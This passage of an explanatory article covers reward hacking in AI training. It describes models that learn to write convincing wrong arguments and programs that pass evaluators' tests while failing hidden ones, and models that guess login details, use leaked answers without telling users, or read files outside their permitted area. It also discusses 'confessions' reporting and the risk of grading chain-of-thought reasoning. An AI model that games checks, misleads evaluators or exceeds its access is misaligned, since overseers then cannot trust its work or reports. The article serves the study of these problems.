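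Changes in the models' work help to explain this. After training, their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used invented evidence that readers found more convincing. Their faulty programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on running their own tests, and the programs often passed all of them. In one example, a program written after training passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27 percent of the full set. The program written before training passed 58 percent of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

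Training rewards a program that fails only on unusual cases but not one that fails an obvious test. It can therefore remove the faults that people notice and leave the others, even if the AI system has no intention to deceive.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for true correctness. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the partial measure caused the problem, rather than training by reward in general.

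Short time limits probably made people easier to mislead, and the study did not test evaluators with more time or skill. The programming reward was also a stand-in for human approval, although it agreed with people's judgements almost as well as people agreed with each other. The results show that ordinary training can make errors harder to see, but not how often this happens in today's much larger models.

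### Shortcuts in later models

By 2026, many training tasks required a model to operate a computer or write software, with an automatic check on the result. A model can sometimes pass such a check without doing the work properly. Anthropic found that some of Mythos 5.1's training tasks had accidentally rewarded guessing login details. The model then took related shortcuts in computer tasks it had not trained on. Anthropic reviewed all its training tasks of this type and removed the faulty ones from future training.

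An employee who learns to game one target may also become more willing to game others. But Anthropic could search its training tasks for the reward that had encouraged the behaviour, while a bank can rarely search an officer's past in the same way.

Newer models do not necessarily cheat more. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in cheating on training tasks at or near the lowest rate among the company's recent models. When the answer to a coding task had leaked into the files, Mythos 5.1 was much less likely than Opus 5 to use it without telling the user, though about as likely as earlier models.

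Such figures include only the cheating that Anthropic detected. The company acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its own tests, caught several recent incidents. In one, Fable 5.1 read files outside the area it was supposed to work in. When the evaluators searched their older records, they found that Fable 5 had done the same thing unnoticed. Developers can also miss errors in finished work, as the people who supervised AI coding agents did.

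### Rewarding an honest report

A developer can also ask a model to report its own faults. In December 2025 OpenAI described "confessions", a training method that rewards a model's report on its own conduct separately from its answer.

Suppose a model writes a program and a report on how it did the work. It takes a shortcut that the grader misses, so the program earns 1 point. If one score covers both the program and the report, admitting the shortcut could reduce that score to 0, so training would favour leaving it out of the report. If an honest report earns a separate point and doesn't affect the program's score, training favours admitting the shortcut. Protected reporting in aviation is based on a similar principle.

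This arrangement has limits even in theory. The model still earns its point for taking the shortcut, so the report may help a developer find the fault but does not discourage the shortcut. If the developer lowered an answer's score because of its report, training would again reward the model for not reporting. Somebody also has to check the reports against known facts, at least in a sample of cases, or training may reward reports that only sound candid. And a model cannot report a mistake it has not detected, such as a false date it treats as correct.

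### Grading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of misconduct. Penalising models for what this monitoring finds can make their reasoning less informative. In September 2026, OpenAI's stated practice was to withhold this reasoning from automated graders.

OpenAI accidentally let graders see its recent models' reasoning during some of their training, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the written reasoning, and RL, or reinforcement learning, is training by reward.) OpenAI published evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and Redwood Research mostly agreed with its analysis.
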